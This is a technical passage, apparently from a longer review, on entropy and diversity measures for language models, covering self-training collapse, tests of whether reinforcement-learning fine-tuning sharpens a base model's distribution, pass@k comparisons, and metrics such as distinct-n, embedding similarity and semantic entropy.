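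In a second run, Mitchell trained on the documents with the highest text-based estimates. The final documents contained 42% more distinct three-word sequences than with random selection. Choosing documents by average token entropy brought no significant improvement. Mitchell attributes this to the narrow spread of scores after the first round, but the filter uses only the order of the scores, which a narrow spread doesn't destroy. More likely, the order had little to do with repetition.

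The significance tests treat the 80 final documents as independent, although they came from a single sequence of training runs for each filter. The tests therefore do not measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The filters ranked similarly with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the ranking is less likely to be an accident of one run.

### When different entropies disagree

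Even with the same texts, the result can depend on how much weight a measure gives to rare outcomes. Rényi entropies make this weight explicit through a number α, called the order:

H_α = log₂(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy of a higher order gives more weight to common outcomes. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is ordinary (Shannon) entropy. Order 2 is called collision entropy.

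Suppose a distribution with probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 changes to three outcomes with probability 1/3 each.

| Order | What it measures | Before (bits) | After (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Logarithm of the number of possible outcomes | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| 1 | Average surprisal | 1.77 | 1.58 |
| 2 | Surprisal of the chance that two draws match | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| ∞ | Surprisal of the most common outcome | 0.74 | 1.58 |

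The values at orders 0 and 1 fall because two outcomes disappear, while those at orders 2 and ∞ rise because the most likely outcome becomes less likely. All four values are correct.

Varentropy, V, measures how quickly the Rényi entropy H_α changes with its order α near α = 1, where the slope is −V/2 in nats. If varentropy is zero, H_α is the same at every order.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) found this kind of disagreement in self-training. The study fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations, and repeated the process with training text sampled at different temperatures. Srivastava then compared the resulting models by sampling from all of them with the same settings.

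These entropies describe how often each word appears in a body of text. They differ from token entropies because a text can use many words even if each was nearly certain in its context. For each order, low training temperatures reduced entropy and high ones increased it, but the temperature at which the effect reversed differed between orders. The last column shows the change in entropy at a training temperature of 1 with no tokens cut off.

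| Order | Temperature at which a loss became a gain | Change at temperature 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.035 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.997 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.962 | +0.94 |
| ∞ | 0.927 | +0.93 |

At a temperature of 1, the number of distinct words fell by 43%, collision entropy rose, and Shannon entropy barely changed. Perplexity on a human-written novel rose to 3.8 times its original value, so the rise in collision entropy did not mean that the model had improved.

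Common function words explain the rise at higher orders. "The" fell from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words, so the most common word dominated the text less even as rare words disappeared. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the analysis, all four entropies fell.

The measured loss of vocabulary also depends on the amount of text sampled. With 13,000 words from each model, it was 24% instead of 43%. With 1,000 words or fewer, the final model used more distinct words than the original. A short sample contains few rare words from either model, so it can fail to show that the final model has lost them.

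The sequence in which the measures changed direction is an exploratory finding, because Srivastava did not specify the analyses in advance. Five new training runs reproduced it for GPT-2. In four further settings, the measure of order ∞ changed direction before the measure of order 0, though the Hindi result was fragile. The temperatures at which the measures changed direction are estimates between tested values. Counting groups of three consecutive words instead of single words reversed the sequence, so the pattern does not apply to every unit of text.

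A default sampler setting also made two measures of diversity disagree. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct came with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. With the penalty, training on truncated samples cut the number of distinct words by 59% but raised collision entropy by 0.47 bits. Without it, collision entropy fell by 1.18 bits. An analyst should therefore check a model's default generation settings as well as the temperature and truncation chosen for the test.

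Entropy can also fall at one order and rise at another without the model being damaged. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human books lowered order 0 by 0.64 bits and raised order ∞ by 0.43 bits, while perplexity on a different book fell by 40%. The model used a smaller vocabulary in its generated text but predicted similar human writing better. To tell such adaptation from degradation, an analyst needs to measure log loss on held-out human text as well as entropy at several orders on equal amounts of output.

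## Testing whether fine-tuning sharpened the base model or changed it

Fine-tuning can make a model more predictable by strengthening the base model's preferences or by replacing them, and entropy can fall by the same amount in both cases. Telling the two apart requires a falsifiable definition of sharpening and a measurement of which outputs gained probability.

### Sharpening as a power of the base distribution

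Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a score computed from the model alone. Their main example of a self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the base model. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it assigns at least 1 − δ of its probability to the base model's most likely response. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model would produce that response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

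That is the end point of sharpening, and the paper also gives a path to it. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

For any reward r, the best possible model is then

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

If the reward is log π_base(y), this becomes the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/λ. A λ of 1/3 gives a power of 4, and the power grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Sharpening in this sense makes a testable claim. For each prompt there is a power β above 1 such that, for every output y,

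log π_tuned(y) = β log π_base(y) − log Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a different reward, typically 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The same formula then multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, e^(1/λ), before rescaling. Two correct solutions with base probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 keep their ratio of 2 to 1, whereas raising the probabilities to the power of 4 would make it 16 to 1. The difference matters most when the base model gives a wrong answer the highest probability. If one correct output has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong output 0.7, raising both to the power of 4 and rescaling lowers the correct output to 0.03, while the correctness reward with λ = 1/3 raises it to 0.90. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a model without sharpening it, by reweighting outputs the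 base model could already produce.

### Why whole outputs differ from single tokens

Lowering the temperature raises each next-token distribution to a power, but it does not raise the distribution over whole outputs to that power. Karan and Du prove this by comparing the weight each method gives to a possible next token x:

temperature: (Σ p(y))^β

whole-output power: Σ p(y)^β

Both sums run over the outputs y that continue the text so far with x. Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of these outputs before applying the power, so it favours a token with many continuations of middling probability, whereas applying the power to whole outputs favours a token with a few very likely continuations.

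Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token outputs. Rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, their example gives:

| Sampling method | ab | ba | bb | Likeliest first token | Entropy of outputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.278 | b | 1.55 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.390 | 0.305 | 0.305 | b | 1.57 |
| Whole-output power 2 | 0.561 | 0.219 | 0.219 | a | 1.43 |

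In this example, lowering the temperature makes the most likely output less likely and slightly raises the entropy of complete outputs. The first token becomes more predictable, but the model chooses b more often, and what follows b is uncertain. Raising the probabilities of complete outputs to a power also changes which first token is most likely, which temperature can never do. A model could therefore fail a token-level test of sharpening and still be a sharpened version of its base model at the level of complete outputs.

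Sampling exactly from the powered distribution would require summing over every possible continuation. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating a draft from a random point and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability under the base model. For their average solution to a mathematics problem, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

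### Why entropy and varentropy cannot decide the matter

Entropy and varentropy don't depend on which token has which probability. In the example below, one tuned distribution comes from squaring the base probabilities, and the other assigns the same four tuned values in reverse order. KL divergence is in bits. The last two columns come from finding the power of the base distribution closest to the tuned one.

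| Distribution | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Varentropy (bits²) | KL from base | Best power | KL from that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sharpened | 0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 0.18 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.045, 0.045, 0.182, 0.727 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 1.68 | −2.2 | 0.29 |

The two tuned distributions have identical entropy and varentropy, although one raises the probability of the base model's most likely outcome and the other reduces it almost to zero. The earlier formula linking varentropy to the effect of temperature doesn't help distinguish them, because it assumes that fine-tuning raised the base model's probabilities to a power.

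KL divergence from the base model separates the two cases here, but a large divergence is not evidence against sharpening, because raising the base model's probabilities to a very high power also moves the distribution far from the base. The best-fitting power and the divergence that remains after the fit are more informative.

### A proposed test

The following procedure is a proposal. Published studies have used some of its steps, but none of the studies described here validates the whole procedure.

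The analyst first collects texts from both models and computes each model's next-token probabilities at every position in all of them, at temperature 1. With p for the base distribution and q for the tuned one, the analyst then chooses a single power β for all positions that minimises the average of D(q ‖ p_β), where p_β is the base distribution raised to β and rescaled. At the minimum, q and p_β have the same average surprisal under the base model, and the total divergence splits exactly in two when averaged over positions:

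D(q ‖ p) = D(q ‖ p_β) + D(p_β ‖ p)

The last term is the part that a change of temperature can explain. It accounts for all 0.18 bits in the sharpened example and for 1.38 of the 1.68 bits in the reversed one. The analyst also has to check that β is above 1, because the reversed example fits fairly well with a β of −2.2, which reverses the base model's preferences.

The test needs to use one power for all positions, because a separate power for each would make it almost impossible to fail. When only two tokens have non-negligible probability and the base model prefers one of them, some power will fit any tuned distribution perfectly.

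Checking token ranks is simpler, because raising the base model's probabilities to any positive power leaves their order unchanged. The analyst can count how often the two models' most likely tokens differ, leaving out positions where the base model's top two were nearly tied. A control run shows how much difference is ordinary. Carlsson and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data can alter about 30% of a hyperfitted model's top predictions.

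Averages over all positions may hide the important changes. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, report that the powered distribution differs from the base distribution mainly at scattered clusters of high-entropy positions. Reporting the fit separately for high- and low-entropy positions would keep thousands of near-certain tokens from hiding a poor fit at the high-entropy ones.

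These checks concern tokens, so the analyst also needs to compare the models on whole outputs. For each prompt, the analyst samples several outputs from each model and computes the log-probability of every output under both. If fine-tuning sharpened the distribution over whole outputs, plotting tuned log-probability against base log-probability gives a straight line with slope β. If training only multiplied the probability of correct outputs by a common factor, the slope among correct outputs would be 1. Comparing outputs of similar length works best, because long outputs have low probabilities under both models, and this alone can produce a nearly straight line.

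High average likelihood under the base model is limited evidence that fine-tuning only sharpened it, because an average can hide large changes at a small share of tokens. Karan and Du scored solutions to mathematics problems under the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that those from its GRPO-trained version were heavily concentrated where the base model's average log-probability per token was highest, as expected from sharpening. But suppose a 6,000-token solution follows the base model everywhere except at 240 tokens, each with 3 extra bits of surprisal. The average surprisal rises by only 0.12 bits per token, while the whole solution becomes 2^720 times less likely. Listing the most surprising tokens in each output would reveal such changes.

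### Nudging a base model with a few words

Yang and colleagues tested whether stock openings such as "Sure" are enough to make a base model predictable. They had the base model Llama-3-70B write most of each answer, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word wherever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. The branching factor fell, and most of the supplied words came early in the answer. Because the smaller model contributed so little text, its abilities are unlikely to explain the fall.

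The result shows that a few words can lead a base model into low-entropy continuations, but not that tuning sharpened the base model. Every borrowed word had a low base probability, because words were borrowed only when the base model gave every token a low probability. A borrowed word might still have been the base model's first choice, in which case the opening would fit sharpening, or it might have ranked far down. Checking the base ranks of the borrowed words would distinguish these cases.

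The experiment also lacks a control that inserts the base model's own most likely word at the same positions. Choosing any word at an uncertain position removes some uncertainty, so these insertions might lower the branching factor too. Only the further drop with the tuned model's words would be due to the smaller model's instruction tuning.

### Convergence on one distribution

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) examined whether tuning selects a preference the base model already had. They gave OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 (which starts from Llama 3.1 8B) 15 tasks that call for a random answer, such as rolling a die or picking a number from 1 to 50. They started each reply with one of 100 phrases, from "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is" to a plain "Answer:", and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase. They did this for the base model and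 again after SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning.

The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening phrase. After SFT, the answers were distributed in nearly the same way whatever the phrase, and they resembled the base model's answers after one particular phrase. Samanta and colleagues call that base-model distribution the seed distribution, comparing the process to a liquid crystallising around a seed crystal. The share of probability on the answers that made up the top 90% of the seed distribution rose through the later stages, to about 1.43 times the base model's share in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. Numbers from 1 to 500 were an exception.

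Such convergence is evidence that fine-tuning did not just sharpen the base model's response to each prompt. For random digits, the base model favoured 7 after one phrase and 1 after another. Sharpening, which raises each distribution to a power, would have strengthened both preferences and made the responses to the two phrases differ more. SFT instead made the model respond to all phrases as the base model had responded to one. The later stages look more like sharpening, but of the SFT model rather than the base model.

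The evidence that the seed came from the base model is weaker, because the researchers chose the seed from 100 candidates for its closeness to the distributions after SFT, and some candidate will always be closest. Their measure of convergence is the seed's largest distance from any distribution after SFT, divided by its largest distance from any base distribution. Suppose one phrase makes the base model choose digits uniformly and another makes it always answer 7. If the model after SFT chooses 3 with 60% probability for every phrase, and the other digits are equally likely, the uniform distribution is the seed and the ratio is only 0.31, although the base model never favoured 3.

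The researchers also found that a seed from one model family matched the other family after SFT, but they again chose it for its similarity to the result. To check whether the matches are better than chance, an analyst could shuffle the digits in the tuned distribution, search for the best seed again, and repeat this many times. A real seed should match the unshuffled distribution much more closely than the best seeds match the shuffled ones. The analyst could also choose a seed using half of the opening phrases and test it on new samples from the tuned model. Choosing it on half of the tasks and testing it on the other half would not work, because each task has its own possible answers.

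### Success over many attempts

The dispute over reinforcement learning centres on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

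The curves can cross when training helps on easy problems but hurts on hard ones. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 10% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model almost never solves the hard one.

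Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at high k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4. The samples are small, but guessing clearly doesn't explain the whole result. The base model also overtook the trained model in programming as k grew, and passing every test by luck is nearly impossible there.

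The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. The crossing pass@k curves support a narrower claim, that training made some problems harder to solve and others easier. Sharpening the base distribution by raising it to a power would do this when wrong solutions are more likely than right ones, but other kinds of training could too. Pass@k also can't show that a solution was impossible before training, because a model gives every finite output some probability. If a model fails all 8,192 attempts, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 0.04%.

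Wu and colleagues compared the models question by question. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved another 2,388. Chance explains some of the turnover, even with at least 1,000 attempts at most questions, but chance alone would have produced about as many gains as losses. The starting model's developers had already fine-tuned it on another model's reasoning, so it was not strictly a base model, and the comparison measures only what reinforcement learning changed.

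Losses also outnumbered gains for the seven other models in the study, though sometimes only slightly. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with either SFT or DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% vs. 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% vs. 55.2%). The same base model and data could therefore produce wider coverage than DAPO achieved.

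*Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that correct solutions used fewer distinct strategies after training in every model for which it reports the figure. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and the set of prompts was limited, so the estimates are uncertain. The paper treats the link between retained strategies and success over 64 attempts as exploratory.

### Token entropy and answer entropy under sharpening

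Token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B while the entropy of their final answers fell. Lowering the temperature cannot raise token entropy at a fixed position, so it could explain the rise on its own only if the trained models had moved into contexts where the next token is less predictable. Measuring the token entropy of each trained model and its base model on the same texts would test this.

Whole-output sharpening can raise token entropy even in the same context. Suppose token a has probability 0.3 and one possible continuation, while token b has probability 0.7, split equally among four continuations. Squaring the probabilities of the complete outputs and renormalizing raises the probability of a to 0.42 and the entropy of the choice between a and b from 0.88 to 0.98 bits. But the total entropy of outputs to the same prompt must fall, because the rule for tokens also applies to complete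 outputs. If canopy entropy rises on a prompt by more than sampling error, whole-output sharpening cannot fully explain the change.

Sharpening can raise or lower answer entropy. Suppose a model reaches one answer through eight solutions with probability 0.1 each and another through a single solution with probability 0.2. Squaring these probabilities changes the split between the answers from 80–20 to 67–33, which raises answer entropy from 0.72 to 0.92 bits. The fall in answer entropy that Wu and colleagues found is therefore compatible with sharpening but is not a test of it.

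Average token entropy can also change because the model succeeds more often. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones. If failures average 0.6 nats per token and successes 0.3, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% lowers the average over attempts from 0.48 to 0.36 nats, even if nothing changes within either group. Comparing entropy before and after fine-tuning separately for successes and failures removes this effect.

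### How much of the gain sharpening can recover

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, sampling from the base model's distribution raised to a power should give similar results. Karan and Du's strongest evidence comes from MATH500, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from GRPO, but low temperature alone recovered 67%.

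Some of the comparisons in which power sampling beat reinforcement learning used a weak baseline. For example, GRPO training on mathematics lowered the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 21.3% to 13.4%. The starting model reached 73.2% with power sampling and 58.5% with low-temperature sampling. These results show that the starting model could do much better than its ordinary samples suggested, but they provide little evidence about how reinforcement learning works when it succeeds.

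In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the reinforcement learning gain on MATH-500 for three base models, much less than Karan and Du found. Zhang, Lu and colleagues already used a temperature of 0.6 for their ordinary samples, so their baseline included part of what Karan and Du counted as a gain. This can't explain the whole difference, because power sampling still recovered 61% of the remaining gain in Karan and Du's Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment when low-temperature sampling was the baseline. The studies also used different models, training data and output limits.

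On harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. This could mean that sharpening does not explain the gain from fine-tuning, or that the sampler failed to reach the powered distribution. Some evidence points to the sampler, since the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Sampler errors also affect favourable results, as Talwar and colleagues argued about similar methods.

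Zhang and colleagues' second experiment avoids this difficulty. At each step, they compared the most likely next token under Qwen3-4B-Base and under its GRPO-trained version. If the two differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. The table gives accuracy on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Method | One attempt | At least one of 16 |
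|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. Lowering the temperature cannot produce these choices because it doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Using the base model's most likely token at the same positions recovered much less. For this model, most of the improvement therefore came from changes in token ranking. Sharpening the distribution over whole outputs could still explain those changes, since it can also change which next token is most likely.

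The useful changes were hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of positions lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In successful responses to problems the base model never solved, about three-quarters of the text-changing replacements were ordinary wording changes, so looking only for words associated with reflection would have missed most of the replacements.

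### Evidence of abilities beyond the base model

With 256 attempts, the mixed decoder also solved more of the AIME problems, at 67.5% compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model had a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. The trained model's choices were therefore useful in a way not visible in its own pass@256, and the decoder could benefit from them without losing as much diversity as the trained model had. The lead over the base model is less certain, with an interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have found new reasoning paths, because the decoder combines two models and a finite number of attempts cannot cover everything the base model might write.

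Wu and colleagues give more direct evidence for a few tasks. On three sets of puzzles, including one-dimensional pattern problems and a graph-colouring task, ProRL-1.5B-v1 stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested, which is much stronger evidence than a lead with one attempt. On another set of hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt and the starting model only 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

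The tasks where the trained model keeps a lasting lead are the best candidates for an ability that was practically out of reach before training. Even on these tasks, training may have made common a solution that the starting model produced only rarely. An analyst could check by computing the probability of each of the trained model's correct solutions y under both models, with q(y) for the trained model and p(y) for the starting model. Averaging p(y)/q(y) over all the trained model's attempts, with wrong attempts counted as zero, estimates the starting model's success rate. The estimate is unbiased if the trained model can produce every correct solution, but a few very large ratios can dominate it when solutions are long. A low estimate would therefore be convincing only if it stayed low across several large sets of attempts.

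## Checking entropy against the diversity of whole outputs

Suppose Model A and Model B both write stories of 100 tokens. Model A's first token selects one of eight stories with equal probability, and that choice determines the other 99 tokens. Model B always tells the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every position.

Model A tells eight different stories and has 3 bits of entropy per output, or 0.03 bits per token. Model B tells one story in 2^100 different wordings and has 100 bits per output, or 1 bit per token. Model B is far more varied by both measures, even though its outputs all tell the same story. The figures are correct, but entropy doesn't account for how much texts differ, so two texts that differ by one synonym count as no more alike than two with different plots.

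Researchers usually check diversity by comparing several outputs per prompt from each model. They look for repeated wording, measure distances between embeddings, or group the outputs by meaning.

### Repeated wording

The simplest measure, distinct-n, is the number of different sequences of n consecutive words divided by the total number of such sequences. A score of 1 means that no sequence repeats. The table shows the expected scores for 16 outputs from each model, assuming that every token is a word and that no word appears at more than one position or in more than one story.

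| Sequence length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 2 words | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 words | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 words | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Model A is more varied in its single words, but Model B is more varied in its four-word sequences. When Model A repeats a story, it repeats sequences of every length. Model B has 16 versions of each four-word sequence, so it repeats the same four words less often.

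Self-BLEU measures how similar outputs are by counting how many of the one- to four-word sequences in each output also appear in others. A higher score means less variety. When each output is compared with ten others, Model A scores about 0.74 and Model B about 0.76, so the measure barely separates them.

Output length affects these scores too. Longer texts reuse more words, which lowers distinct-n even if the content is just as varied. Cheng and colleagues warn that tuned models can look less diverse merely because they write more. Cutting all outputs to the same length helps, but short samples can hide a loss of vocabulary. In Srivastava's self-training experiment, vocabulary shrank even though the share of distinct words within 100-word windows rose from 0.746 to 0.841.

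Distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU barely reflected that loss of vocabulary. They changed by at most 0.024 on average, and the direction differed between training runs. Srivastava computed self-BLEU on text divided at line breaks. With fixed 50-token windows instead, self-BLEU fell in all five runs, which would suggest that the text had become more varied.

### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Given n outputs with embeddings e₁ to e_n, a common measure of diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs:

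D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the corresponding similarity, 1 − D, to study repeated answers to open-ended requests. They drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

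A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues found that randomly paired responses had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answer different requests, so they share neither topic nor format. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes this comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

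*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured a more relevant baseline, the similarity between responses to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the original effect remains. Neither study collected human answers, so we can't tell whether people's answers would have been more varied.

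Comparing a tuned model with its base model requires no fixed threshold, but a change in style can still look like a loss of ideas. If tuning teaches a model to begin every answer with the same kind of introduction, answers with different ideas will have more similar embeddings. An analyst can check for this by measuring, within each model, the similarity between outputs that express different ideas. If that similarity is also higher in the tuned model, part of the apparent loss comes from style or format.

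An average distance also doesn't show how many ideas the outputs contain. If a model splits its outputs equally between two ideas that are 0.8 apart, the average is 0.4. Eight equally common ideas, each 0.46 from the others, give about the same average.

Embeddings can understate the diversity of long outputs. Cheng and colleagues explain that an embedding has a fixed size and often averages over the whole text, which can dilute differences between texts. In the simplest case, where the words' vectors vary independently around a common average, making two texts ten times longer divides the expected squared distance between their embeddings by ten.

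Measured diversity can instead be too high when a model doesn't follow the task. Cheng and colleagues found that tuned models asked to continue an unfinished sentence sometimes commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted. Mixing these replies with ordinary continuations increases the average distance between outputs, even though the continuations may be no more varied.

### Clusters and labels

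The number of ideas found by clustering embeddings depends heavily on the method. Jiang and colleagues plotted responses to "Write a metaphor about time" in two dimensions and identified two prominent regions, one where responses compared time to a river and one where they compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics, and found that two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings. Clustering the full embeddings gave between 4 and 52 clusters, depending on the topic, method and settings.

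They then had a language model identify what each of their 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% and the weaver in 13.6%. Most responses therefore shared one idea, though there were many less common alternatives. Neither the two regions nor the number of clusters shows this pattern.

These labels can also produce very different diversity estimates depending on which responses are included. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an effective number of comparisons, the exponential of the entropy of their shares, and obtained 6.23. That figure included 132 responses that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Most of the apparent variety came from five models that tended to offer lists, so it included variety within responses as well as between them.

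### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of outputs that share a meaning or label, with each group's share of the outputs as its probability. If the analyst groups stories by plot, Model A has a semantic entropy of 3 bits and Model B has zero, which correctly ranks Model A's plots as more diverse.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, applied this measure to stories beginning "Once upon a time". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion. A separate language model, the judge, gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, location, genre and imagery. The researchers computed the entropy of the labels for each attribute and averaged the eight results.

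Larger base models told more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly told less varied ones. The exception was Llama 3, whose stories had roughly the same variety at every size when one prompt asked for several different stories. Asking for several stories made the tuned models' stories more varied, but still less varied than those of their base models.

Publicly released models may differ in their fine-tuning as well as their size, so Springer and colleagues also pretrained and fine-tuned their own.

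| Parameters | Base model | After SFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

SFT reduced semantic entropy at every model size. The evidence that larger models lose more is weaker here than in the released models, because the largest model lost less than the middle one and ended with the highest entropy of the three.

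A further experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about a narrower range of topics. Because the model and the number of examples stayed the same, the difference probably comes from the variety of the training data.

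The researchers also tried to preserve variety by training models to write short tags for features such as topic and location before each response. They excluded the tags from the fine-tuning loss so that the model would keep the variety of tags it had learned in pretraining. For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, this raised semantic entropy from 6.88 to 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap with the base model. The method required pretraining on tagged documents, so adding tags only during fine-tuning would not have worked.

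### How judges and grouping rules fail

One-word labels can separate stories that mean the same thing. "Forest" and "woods" count as different locations, and giving the hero a new name raises the score even if nothing else changes. Reporting the entropy of each attribute separately would show whether tuning narrowed the plots or only the names. The judge's labels may also be unreliable for incoherent stories, and random labels raise entropy.

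Comparing outputs in pairs avoids fixed labels but requires a rule for turning the judgements into groups. Cheng and colleagues sampled 24 outputs per prompt and had a judge compare each pair in both orders. They linked two outputs only if the judge called them similar both times, then treated each set of connected outputs as one group. This rule can group outputs that have little in common, because the first and third outputs end up together whenever both are linked to the second.

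An analyst can test the judge by having people group a sample of outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include both models because a judge that misses differences between polished answers but detects them between rambling ones would make the models appear to differ in diversity when they don't.

### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts distinct answers instead of computing their entropy. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), a model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and a smaller language model sorts the answers into groups. The score is the number of groups. The benchmark has 100 prompts chosen by its developers and 1,000 from real conversations with chatbots.

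The grouping treats two answers as different if someone who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the developers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers to train the sorting model. If it sorted the two story-writing models' outputs perfectly, ten outputs from Model A would contain an average of 5.9 different stories, and ten from Model B would contain one.

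The count depends on the number of outputs, since Model A would probably produce all eight stories in a sample of 100. It also ignores how often each answer appears. Ten outputs split 7, 1, 1, 1 and ten split 3, 3, 2, 2 both contain four distinct answers, but their semantic entropies are 1.36 and 1.97 bits. Fine-tuning could therefore make one answer much more common without changing the count.

A model can also raise the count by writing nonsense, because each piece of nonsense may form its own group. NoveltyBench therefore has a second score that includes quality. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), this score adds up quality ratings only for new answers, and each answer has 0.8 times the weight of the one before it, so the tenth counts for about 13% as much as the first.

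### Variation within and between contexts

Text can have a varied vocabulary even if nearly every token is certain, because different contexts lead to different tokens. Srivastava expresses this with an identity based on concentration, the probability that two independent draws from a distribution give the same token:

C_pooled = C_within − variation between contexts

C_within is the average concentration of the next-token distributions in individual contexts. C_pooled is the concentration of the average of those distributions. The last term, which Srivastava writes as V, is the variance of each token's probability across contexts, summed over the vocabulary, not varentropy.

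The identity follows from the definition of variance. For each token, the variance of its probability equals the average squared probability minus the square of the average probability. Summing the first term over all tokens gives C_within, and summing the second gives C_pooled.

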